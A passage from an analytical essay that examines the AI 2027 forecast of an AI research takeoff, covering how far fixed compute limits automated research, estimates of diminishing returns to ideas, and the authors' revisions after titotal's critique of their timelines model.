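Newman found this helpful but not decisive, because the doubt was about activities other than thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data. If such activities exist, the comparison isn't symmetrical, because the automated company would speed up only its researchers' work.

Even a small amount of work that AI can't speed up could change the forecast's dates. Suppose that such work, like collecting data from people, makes up 1% of the human-only research in each stage, or 1.2 of the 118 years. If the rest of the research has to wait for it, takeoff lasts about 2 years instead of ten months. If both can happen at the same time, it lasts about 1.6 years. Most of the delay comes in the last stage, where 1% of 95 years is almost a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect synthetic data to reduce the need for human data, but they don't estimate by how much.

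Nobody has published a full list of the activities involved. Newman asked for one in his second post, noting that Owen's interviews concentrate on experiments and leave out the creation of evaluations, datasets and simulated training environments. In January 2026, Toner, Beers and colleagues, including Newman, Greenblatt and Larsen, published *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It also finds too little research to support a widely accepted picture of this work, but it lists collecting and generating datasets among the typical tasks of research engineers. So by Lifland's own rule, at least some data collection should count.

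But work outside the usual cycle of experiments doesn't always resist automation. One company employee told the workshop they had used internal AI tools to generate around 1,000 training environments, far more than one person could have built.

Toner and colleagues also describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Some work would then always resist automation, even if AI eventually mastered every task researchers do today. They doubt that evidence can settle the matter in advance. People who expect fast progress see each newly automated task as a step towards automating the rest, while sceptics see it as one of the easy ones. One indicator they suggest is whether human researchers keep having to take on new, hard-to-automate tasks as AI takes over their old ones.

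## Testing how far a fixed supply of chips limits the speedup

Even an AI that does a researcher's whole job has to wait for experiments to finish. Researchers who think 30 times faster get more thinking done during each experiment, but they have only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore count 30-fold speed as only a sevenfold gain. Many critics expect much less, because AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. Greenblatt and Lifland expect a large gain, but they also consider the size of the gain one of the biggest cruxes in the debate over automated AI research.

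The sevenfold figure comes from a guess that every tenfold cut in compute leaves researchers with 40% of their previous speed. Under that assumption, faster thinking always brings faster progress, but if chips are a hard bottleneck, the rate of progress approaches a ceiling.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

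Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and α is the weight given to compute. ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ.

If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and progress can never exceed α^(1/ρ) times its starting pace, however much labour the lab adds. If σ is exactly 1, progress has no upper limit, and each tenfold increase in labour multiplies it by the same factor, as in Kokotajlo and Lifland's 40% rule.

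Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates ceilings on the speedup for several values of ρ, giving labour and compute equal weight. The table adds the effect of 30 times as much labour, and of 900 times as much, which is what 30 times as many workers would provide if each worked 30 times as fast.

| σ | ρ | Speedup from 30 times the labour | Speedup from 900 times the labour | Ceiling |
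|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 12 | 298 | None |
| 1 | 0 | 5.5 | 30 | None |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 4.1 | 10 | 32 |
| About 0.7 | −0.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Small differences in σ determine whether AI 2027's multipliers are possible. If extra labour were the only source of the speedup, a multiplier of 25 would require a σ of at least 0.82, and a multiplier of 2,000 would require at least 0.92. Under the calendar-time formula, if the multiplier followed the forecast up to a ceiling and then stopped rising, takeoff would last about four years with a ceiling of 32 and about 21 years with a ceiling of 5.7.

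The ceiling on the speedup also depends on the weight given to compute. At a σ of 0.83, raising that weight from one-half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6.

### The argument from manufacturing

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett argue that compute would soon stop a takeoff driven by software alone. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, they write, such a takeoff would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought wasn't sure how they reached the tenfold figure, but reconstructed the argument as implying that progress could speed up at most about sixfold.

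Erdil and Barnett also report that, among the software fields they compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They add that scientists have automated much of their programming without causing an explosion of scientific progress. They concede that all this evidence is of low quality and that AI research could be an exception.

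Forethought's main objection is that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas a takeoff would change it by orders of magnitude. The estimates also count extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to find that substitution between labour and capital is easier, perhaps because producers invent methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Fast AIs might reorganise a lab's research in this way in days or weeks.

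Forethought also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, and concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. This step comes close to assuming the answer, since the ceiling is what is in dispute. Forethought also relies partly on Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of eight researchers, so its conclusion is not independent support for AI 2027. Forethought gives only a 10% to 40% chance that software alone would produce a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year.

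Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that their forecast already allows for scarce compute, and that the disagreement is about how much the scarcity matters. They point to their survey, to how steadily models have improved for a fixed amount of compute, and to the very high pay of top researchers. High pay does suggest that skill is valuable even when chips are scarce.

But Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes even more of a leading lab's research budget, about two-thirds. If labs divide their money efficiently and σ is 1, labour has an exponent of only one-third. Thinking 30 times faster would then make research 3.1 times faster, instead of the 7.7 times that the 40% rule gives when calculated correctly. With the rest of the forecast's calculation unchanged, the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would fall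 from about 28 to about 11.

A low σ would weaken this step less if the 40% guess were right. With α chosen to match that guess, a 30-fold increase in speed still gives a 6.5-fold gain at the manufacturing value of σ. But the ceiling would be about 22, so no amount of extra labour could produce a multiplier of 25.

The later multipliers depend on whether better research taste acts like extra compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland get from 25 to 250 by assuming that better taste makes each experiment ten times as valuable. In the formula, this resembles having ten times the compute, not ten times the labour. When labour is already abundant, ten times the compute gives almost ten times the progress, even if labour and compute are strong complements. If taste does act like extra compute, a chip shortage therefore threatens the gains from speed and numbers more than the gains from taste.

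### Estimates from four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one lab in one year. Their method assumes that labs choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. As compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a lab should buy more compute per employee, and they estimate σ from the size of that response.

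Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58 when they used raw compute as the input, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. When they instead used the number of near-frontier experiments (those close in size to the lab's largest training runs), the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

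The same behaviour by a lab can give different values of σ, depending on whether compute is measured in raw terms or in near-frontier experiments. As a simplified example, suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the largest training runs grow 100-fold, and a lab buys 100 times as much compute per researcher. Measured in raw compute, the lab responded to a tenfold fall in price by buying 100 times as much, so σ is 2. But a near-frontier experiment now needs 100 times the compute, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. The lab still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before, so σ measured in experiments is 0.

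Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar, but the elasticity of substitution of 0.89 is on the other side of 1, the threshold below which a fixed supply of chips limits the speedup. With equal weights on chips and labor, it implies a ceiling of about 325, which would allow a multiplier of 250 but not 2,000. The standard error is 0.10, so the estimate is also compatible with no ceiling.

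The data on research compute are the weakest part of the study. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training. They applied that ratio to every lab in every year, which in effect fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

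The ratio is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. The value of σ would change if the ratio shifted over the decade, but not if the ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout.

Historical trends alone can't show how far a fixed supply of chips limits the speedup, because labs added researchers and chips at the same time. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress. If that were true, the multiplier would stay at 1 however good AI systems became at research. Their model fits OpenAI's progress from 2018 to 2025, but they show that a version with human labour leads to the same equation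 if labour and compute grow at similar rates.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Greenblatt's thought experiment about slow companies avoids estimating σ by inferring the benefit of extra labour from the harm of removing labour. All three imaginary companies have the same total compute, 10 million H100-years.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
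| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading lab | Typical of a leading lab that hired rapidly | Among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year of work by AIs that are 50 times faster than people. It has proportionally fewer chips because an hour of an AI's own time provides only a fiftieth as much compute as a calendar hour.

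Greenblatt guessed a slowdown of at least ten times for SlowCorp and a speedup of about 20 times for AutomatedCorp, whose advantage in staff is larger. The speedup guess is slightly less optimistic than AI 2027, which forecasts a multiplier of 25 from AIs that are only 30 times faster and 30 times as numerous.

The comparison may not be symmetrical. Extra staff become less useful as a company grows, so Greenblatt made SlowCorp's workforce only one-fifth the size of NormalCorp's but AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger. A week may also be too short for people to get started on anything, which would exaggerate SlowCorp's handicap. Losing a few outstanding researchers might hurt a company more than raising everyone else to their level would help it.

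The compute bottleneck is the most important possible asymmetry between SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt compares it to growing wheat, where a farm with 100 times less water would produce far less but a farm with 100 times more would gain little. The production function gives the same pattern. With equal weights and the manufacturing value of σ, cutting labour 50-fold makes research 14 times slower, while increasing it 50-fold makes research only 3.5 times faster. Someone who believes in a hard bottleneck can therefore agree that SlowCorp would be severely slowed and still expect little speedup at AutomatedCorp.

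Greenblatt replies that returns are unlikely to fall suddenly at today's particular mix of labour and compute. Research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that started the deep learning boom, and it is still useful. Greenblatt also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and have weaker researchers. These aliens could doubt that human-level labour would help them much, for the same reasons that people doubt AutomatedCorp. They would be wrong if SlowCorp really is far slower than NormalCorp.

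One commenter objected that the field had years to adapt as compute grew, whereas SlowCorp has to use methods designed for a different mix of chips and researchers. It would have 625,000 chips per researcher and no good way to use them. A fairer SlowCorp would have developed under its own constraints from the start, with more parallel training runs and more automated tuning. The commenter did not know how fast that company would be. If it did much better than Greenblatt's SlowCorp, the argument would support a smaller speedup for AutomatedCorp.

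### Whether small experiments are enough

Another commenter on the SlowCorp essay argued that the growth in compute since AlexNet is the wrong evidence, because the number of near-frontier experiments didn't grow with it. Small experiments may teach researchers nothing about large models. For example, a model the size of GPT-2 is probably too weak to learn to use tools or reason at length, so no number of experiments on such models would have shown how to train those skills.

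Greenblatt suggested that an automated lab could aim for a smaller model, with a training run about 1,000 times smaller than the largest it could do, and run many experiments near that size. Greenblatt estimated that the lab would lose a little over four years of algorithmic progress this way, which it could make up in about ten weeks with a multiplier of 20. The commenter agreed that this was a plausible strategy.

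Forethought answers the objection with historical evidence. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but weaker evidence that very small experiments are enough, because a leading lab's medium-sized experiments now use far more compute than its largest ones once did.

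*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) makes that last point, and argues that the most valuable advances need large amounts of compute to find and confirm. In a model with 165 million parameters, Josephson's team combined three improvements that work at any scale and got the same performance with about 3.5 times less compute. By comparison, Josephson credits the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, with a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale.

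In the comments on Josephson's essay, Greenblatt replied that an advance can be most useful at large scale and still be easy to discover at small scale. Researchers found the transformer and the two other largest advances in the essay with experiments that would take roughly an hour on one H100. Josephson's team had also tested only one method that it classified as dependent on scale. That method, multi-query attention, saves memory when a model is running, but the team measured its effect on training. A later comment in the same thread cites OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's performance from runs 1,000 times smaller. This shows that labs can forecast the results of a known method, but not that they can discover every new method with small experiments.

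Algorithmic gains seem to be greater with large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Software progress might therefore slow down if the supply of chips were fixed. But the multiplier compares two labs with the same chips, and both would slow down. The effect would mainly lengthen the forecast's estimates of how long humans would take without AI help. It would lower the multiplier only if AIs depended on larger experiments more than people do.

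Automation also creates a new demand for chips, because AI researchers run on them. Greenblatt estimates that cutting compute to a fifth would slow a lab with human researchers by a factor of about 2 and a fully automated lab by a factor of about 3.5. In the AI 2027 forecast, OpenBrain reserves only 5% of its compute for running its AI researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

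### Experiments that vary the researcher or the budget

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most direct test so far. It keeps compute fixed and changes who chooses the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and human experts eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one H100. The same AI coder ran all the experiments, so differences in coding skill could not affect the result.

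The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Better choices can therefore replace some compute, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume when they treat research taste as a multiplier on experiments. But the tasks were small and gave quick feedback, so the result doesn't show whether the same skill would save compute in frontier-scale research.

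Extra thinking is less useful when an agent has chosen a poor approach. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents trying to improve other models used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as a simpler baseline. On an easy set of mathematics problems, about 90% of the gain came in the first half of the token budget. On harder tasks, the agents mostly spent the extra tokens refining their original strategy instead of finding a better one.

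More freedom to divide up compute also generally lowered agents' performance in *MLS-Bench* (2026). Agents working on language model training could normally make three full-sized runs. When they could instead spend the compute from two of those runs on experiments of any size, only one of five models improved, and it used little of the budget. This is evidence against the gains that AI 2027 expects from smaller experiments, at least for models of that generation. Claude Opus 4.6, which spent heavily and did worse, is older than the model that beat the experts on TasteVal.

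Larger budgets brought diminishing returns in *ResearchGym* (2026) too. Agents typically stopped improving after about nine hours and then spent much of their compute on debugging and repeating similar experiments. A person might have used the remaining budget better, so the plateau doesn't measure how far compute limits research in general.

None of these experiments varies both labour and compute at the scale of a leading lab, which a reliable estimate of σ would require. Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, still called the 2025 estimates inconclusive. They suggested that labs randomly vary both inputs, perhaps using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make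 with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

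## Testing whether progress slows as ideas get harder to find

Scarce chips limit how much AI can speed up research at a given moment. Progress can also slow if each improvement takes more research than the last. If AI makes a lab 25 times faster, but the next improvement takes 25 times as much work as the previous one, the lab improves no faster than before.

The multiplier covers only how much AI speeds up research. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for ideas getting harder to find through their estimates of the time humans alone would need for each stage of takeoff, which rise from 4 years for the first stage to 19 for the second and 95 for the third.

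### An error in the timelines model

The companion model, which forecast when the superhuman coder (SC) would arrive, treated the two questions as one. As Lifland explained to AXRP, the model mistakenly assumed that if AI doubled a lab's research speed, the lab's software efficiency (how much capability it gets from a given amount of compute) would grow twice as fast for as long as the speedup lasted. But the lab would also use up ideas twice as fast, so it would soon reach harder ones.

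Suppose that efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles, and that research effort grows 2.3-fold a year, roughly as fast as OpenAI's staff has grown since late 2022, according to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If AI then permanently doubles the pace of research, efficiency grows twice as fast at first, but only about 28% faster after a year and 10% faster after two. In the long run, efficiency growth returns to its normal rate, and the lab has twice the efficiency it would otherwise have had.

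The error made the forecast predict a superhuman coder too early. The December 2025 model corrects this by giving each additional unit of research a smaller effect on efficiency.

Lifland said the takeoff model does not share the error because it compares "like to like". For example, the 19 years that people would need to get from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a superintelligent one (SIAR) already allow for the easy ideas being gone, and the calculation never carries over a growth rate from an earlier stage.

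This defends the method but not its estimates of how long the work would take humans alone. For the first stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland used intuition to try to account for ideas getting harder to find. For the later stages, they used a formula.

### Deriving the human-only times

The formula assumes that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles AI research ability a fixed number of times, *r*. If *r* is 2, for example, doubling cumulative effort quadruples that ability.

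Kokotajlo and Lifland start from the point when AI can match OpenBrain's median researcher. They guess that people will have accumulated about 10 years' worth of research by then, at the 2025 pace, and would need another 5 years to produce an SAR. Going from 10 to 15 years' worth is 0.58 doublings. From their survey of the best and median researchers, they take the gain in ability to be about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an *r* of about 4. If people needed another 10 years instead of 5, the total would double once and *r* would be 2.3.

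By definition, the gap between an SAR and a SIAR is twice as large on a logarithmic scale as the gap between the median researcher and an SAR. It therefore takes twice as many doublings of effort:

H = S₂ × (S₂/S₁)² − S₂

Here H is the human-only time from SAR to SIAR, S₁ is the accumulated research when AI matches the median researcher, and S₂ is the accumulated research at the SAR. If S₁ is 10 years and S₂ is 15 years, accumulated research has to grow by a factor of 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, which takes the published 19 years. If S₂ is 20 years instead, H is 60 years.

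For the last stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a jump 1.5 times as large as the one from SAR to SIAR, which gives about 80 years by the same method. Their published median is 95 years because it comes from a simulation that varies the inputs, including the size of the jump, which has an 80% interval from 0.3 to 7.5.

The formula doesn't contain *r*. The human-only times follow from guesses of 10 years of accumulated research and 5 more years needed, and *r* is a by-product that can be compared with other people's estimates. The 10 is a quick estimate, but the results depend heavily on it. If people had accumulated only 5 years of research and still needed another 5, the later stages would take 30 and 280 years. With 20 years accumulated, they would take 14 and 37.

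The two guesses may also be in different units. Kokotajlo and Lifland count the 10 years at the 2025 pace, but human-only time is measured at the pace of the larger staff OpenBrain would have in 2027. If that staff were four times as large, 5 years of its work would equal 20 years at the 2025 pace. The total would then rise from 10 years to 30 instead of 15. That would lower *r* to about 1.5 and lengthen the second stage from 19 years to 60.

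### Estimates from past software progress

Epoch AI and others estimate *r* from history, using a standard equation from growth economics. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives it as:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of software efficiency, A. E is research effort, θ is a constant, λ is the parallelization exponent, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this equation *r* is λ/β.

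Once AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, effort grows in proportion to efficiency. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time only if λ is larger than β, which means an *r* above 1. With an *r* below 1, progress continues but slows down. (The newer AI Futures model describes the same behaviour with *b*, the length of one doubling divided by the length of the doubling before it.)

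Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each change improves it. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran, and estimated an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Its median estimates for four other software fields were above 1, but for each field it had only an average rate of progress over several years. All five estimates are uncertain enough that the true value could be on the other side of 1. All are well above the roughly 0.3 that economists have estimated for the American economy as a whole.

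Ho and Whitfill later used the number of published papers to measure effort in AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports their central estimates as 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* from OpenAI's own inputs. At continuous annual rates, its compute spending grew by about 1.3, its staff by 0.85 and the efficiency of training by 1.1. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, total input grew by 1.15, which gives an *r* of about 0.96. This estimate leaves out the academic research that OpenAI drew on, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise *r*.

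All these values assume that research effort can grow as fast as the AI workforce, which it can't if the supply of chips is fixed. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour has a weight of only one-third, the effective *r* is a third of the measured one. This puts all their estimates below 1, with the figure for language models falling to 0.63.

That lower figure is the fairer comparison with AI 2027's *r* of 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure research ability by how much faster research goes at a company with a given amount of compute, so their figure already includes the effect of scarce chips. They nevertheless compare it directly with estimates by Tom Davidson, whose 2023 report modelled AI takeoff using growth economics. His best guess in 2022 was 2, and he later lowered it to 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that 2 is within their range of uncertainty.

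The AI 2027 multipliers imply an *r* below 4 for the later stages. Between SAR and SIAR, the multiplier rises tenfold while accumulated research grows from 15 to 34 years, so *r* is about 2.8. Between SIAR and artificial superintelligence (ASI), the multiplier rises eightfold while accumulated research grows from 34 to 129 years, so *r* is about 1.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect *r* to decline as AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

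The table shows how the forecast would change with other values of *r*. The published multipliers and the 15 years of accumulated research at the SAR stay the same, and the calendar-time formula is used to convert the results.

| *r* after the SAR | Source of the value | Human-only time, SAR to SIAR | Human-only time, SIAR to ASI | Calendar time, SC to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8, then 1.6 | Published forecast | 19 years | 95 years | 0.85 years |
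| 4 | Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation | 12 years | 18 years | 0.6 years |
| 2 | Davidson, 2022 | 32 years | 87 years | 1.1 years |
| 1.2 | Davidson, later | 87 years | 480 years | 2.6 years |
| 1 | Threshold for acceleration | 135 years | 1,050 years | 4.3 years |
| 0.83 | Computer chess | 225 years | 2,700 years | 8.5 years |
| 0.63 | Language models, fixed chips | 560 years | 15,000 years | 35 years |

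The takeoff times in the slow cases are somewhat too long, because with a constant *r* the multiplier would rise earlier in each stage than it does in the formula. At an *r* of 1, takeoff would last about 3 years instead of 4.3, and at 0.63, about 20 years instead of 35.

Lowering *r* from 2.8 to 2 barely changes the length of takeoff, but lowering it from 2 to 1 makes takeoff about four times as long. A lower *r* means the multipliers are reached later, but it doesn't make them wrong.

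Writing for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett consider a self-sustaining software takeoff about as likely as not if researchers' effort is the only input, but they expect the need for experiments to stop it early. Kokotajlo and Lifland take this to mean that *r* is near or below 1, and reply that it will probably stay well above 1. The two groups also disagree about how far software can improve in total. Epoch AI's economic model, GATE, has a default limit of 10,000 times today's efficiency, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider far too low. Davidson's model has a default limit of a trillion times.

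### Cheaper old abilities or new ones

Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute most of their disagreement with Davidson to how he measures progress. Measuring "down", in their terms, means asking how much less compute the algorithms of 2025 need to match the AI of 2015. Measuring "up" means asking how much more compute the algorithms of 2015 would need to match the AI of 2025. Historical estimates mostly measure down, because researchers can retrain a small old model cheaply but can't run an old algorithm with billions of times more compute.

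Measuring how much more compute old algorithms would need to match today's abilities could give a much larger gain. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would never play as well as the best chess programs, even after billions of years of study. Similarly, some old algorithms might never reach today's abilities with any amount of compute. Davidson doubles his estimate of *r* to allow for new abilities, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think this increase is too small.

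Some evidence suggests that measured progress depends on the scale of the models compared. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of models with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at the scale of frontier models. Changes that help more at larger scales contributed 2,700-fold, and the remaining gain of about 2.6-fold doesn't depend on scale. A comparison at small scale would therefore miss nearly all the progress. But this evidence also counts against a takeoff on a fixed supply of chips, since labs got much of that gain while they were scaling up.

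Measuring up doesn't by itself show that *r* is 4. If an old algorithm could never match a new one, the measured gain is infinite, but that doesn't measure how much faster the new AI does research. Ho and Whitfill agree that counting extra copies misses something, since even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 might achieve little, but they think a better measure could move *r* in either direction. Smarter researchers might be worth far more than additional ones, which would raise *r*. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, so measuring output by intelligence would lower *r*.

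### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, starts from a similar objection to counting copies. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model avoids this by dividing AI research into tasks and separating progress in capability, the share of those tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI does on them per unit of compute.

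Progress accelerates indefinitely only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall speedup, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the lab has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

Each kind of progress has its own *r*, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli calculates *r* for efficiency by dividing its growth rate by that of research labour. The efficiency growth rate combines four estimates, with the most weight on the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The result is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

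Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. These horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths vary in METR's tests, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work that people still do. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute. He also assumes that AI labour can only partly make up for tasks that still need people, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. This gives a capability estimate of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

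When Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random, both figures exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, and the efficiency figure was the lower of the two in 80%. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is growing. Progress accelerated indefinitely in 85% of the fifth of cases with the fastest growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

Some economists do not treat efficiency as the limit. In 2026, Cunningham and Shetty modelled AI research as apple picking, with AI able to reach only the apples below a certain height. AI labour is abundant in their model, so progress depends on raising that height. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, also writing in 2026, included feedback between AI and the rest of the economy, which could keep progress accelerating where software alone would not. AI 2027's forecast excludes this feedback by holding the supply of chips fixed.

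Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 is much closer to Davidson's later estimate than to AI 2027's 4, and it may be too high for a takeoff on fixed chips. The model leaves out the compute used for experiments. If total research input grew by 1.15 a year, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, the efficiency figure would be 0.8 even before any reduction for fixed chips.

However, the model describes the period before AI can do every research task, so it fits the stage from SC to SAR better than the later ones. After the SAR, people no longer slow down any research task, and further acceleration depends on efficiency and on AI becoming better than the best researchers. Tadepalli counts such improvement as a gain in efficiency, but estimates efficiency mainly from the cost of reaching a fixed test score, which would not reflect superhuman research taste. Such taste is the main source of acceleration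 in AI 2027 after the SAR, so the 1.07 can't rule out the higher *r* that Kokotajlo and Lifland need. The historical record doesn't directly support the higher *r* either, because no AI had superhuman research taste in the years these estimates cover.

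## How the authors rebuilt the model after the critiques

The AI Futures Project has changed its view on whether progress keeps accelerating. Its April 2025 figures imply that each doubling of the multiplier takes less time than the last. In the median case of its December 2025 model, better research taste alone is not enough to shorten each doubling. The project first rebuilt the timelines model for the superhuman coder (SC).

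### The critique of the early speedups

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), a computational physicist writing as titotal went through the timelines model's code line by line. titotal did not examine the takeoff forecast, so the critique does not test its multipliers from 25 to 2,000. But the timelines model also relied on an assumption about how much AI would speed up research before the arrival of a superhuman coder (SC).

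Lifland and Jurkovic first estimated how long it would take to reach an SC with no further speedup from AI, then shortened that time using a speedup multiplier. The multiplier started at about 1.1 and rose exponentially with the share of the work completed. If the SC's multiplier is 5, for example, the multiplier halfway through the work is about 2.3. The code then averaged this multiplier with a fixed multiplier of 1 for compute, because faster research doesn't make chips arrive sooner.

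titotal ran the same curve backwards. Since 2025 was not a special year, a sound formula should also describe the years before it. For 2022, the curve gave a total pace of about 0.6, compared with about 1.1 in 2025. titotal put the increase at 66%, although dividing 1.1 by 0.6 gives 83%. Jurkovic had guessed that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

The mismatch is larger for algorithmic progress alone, the subject of Jurkovic's guess. If compute always counts as 1, a total of 0.6 means algorithms were improving at a rate of 0.2. The curve therefore implies algorithmic progress became more than five times faster in three years.

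titotal calculated that the SC's multiplier would have to be just 1.17 for the curve to pass through 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025. A curve that stays nearly flat until AIs can finish whole projects, and then rises steeply, could fit both the small early speedups and a multiplier of 5, so this result doesn't show that an SC would help so little. titotal also thought a badly chosen equation was the more likely explanation for the low figure.

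In the version of the model that Lifland and Jurkovic preferred, removing the speedups made Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder (SC) four years later.

titotal's longest objection was to a second source of acceleration. The model gave a probability of about 40% to a curve in which each doubling of AIs' time horizon, as METR measures it, takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond. The code then applied the research speedups on top, so even the case labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially.

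### What the authors accepted

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent a typical run of the model. They also dropped one of their arguments for a shrinking doubling time and promised to explain that the "exponential" case accelerates too.

The authors did not answer the objection about early speedups. Lifland wrote that they hadn't had time to study that part of the critique, and that the speedups' overall effect seemed intuitively reasonable. They still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility, and they defended using judgment where data were missing, but titotal had complained that the write-up made those judgments look like measurements.

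Lifland had already revised the model by the time the critique appeared. The revision added a labour pool and a stock of past research, and moved Lifland's median for an SC to 2030, but it kept the old formula for the early speedups. titotal was unconvinced, partly because nobody had checked the new version against past progress either. titotal also argued that a more complicated model is often worse when there are so few data points.

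The AI Futures Project conceded much more in December 2025. It reported that its interpolation had been too optimistic about the early speedups and that the old model had neglected diminishing returns to research. It also reported that correcting the model had changed its forecasts more than new evidence about AI had.

### How the new model works

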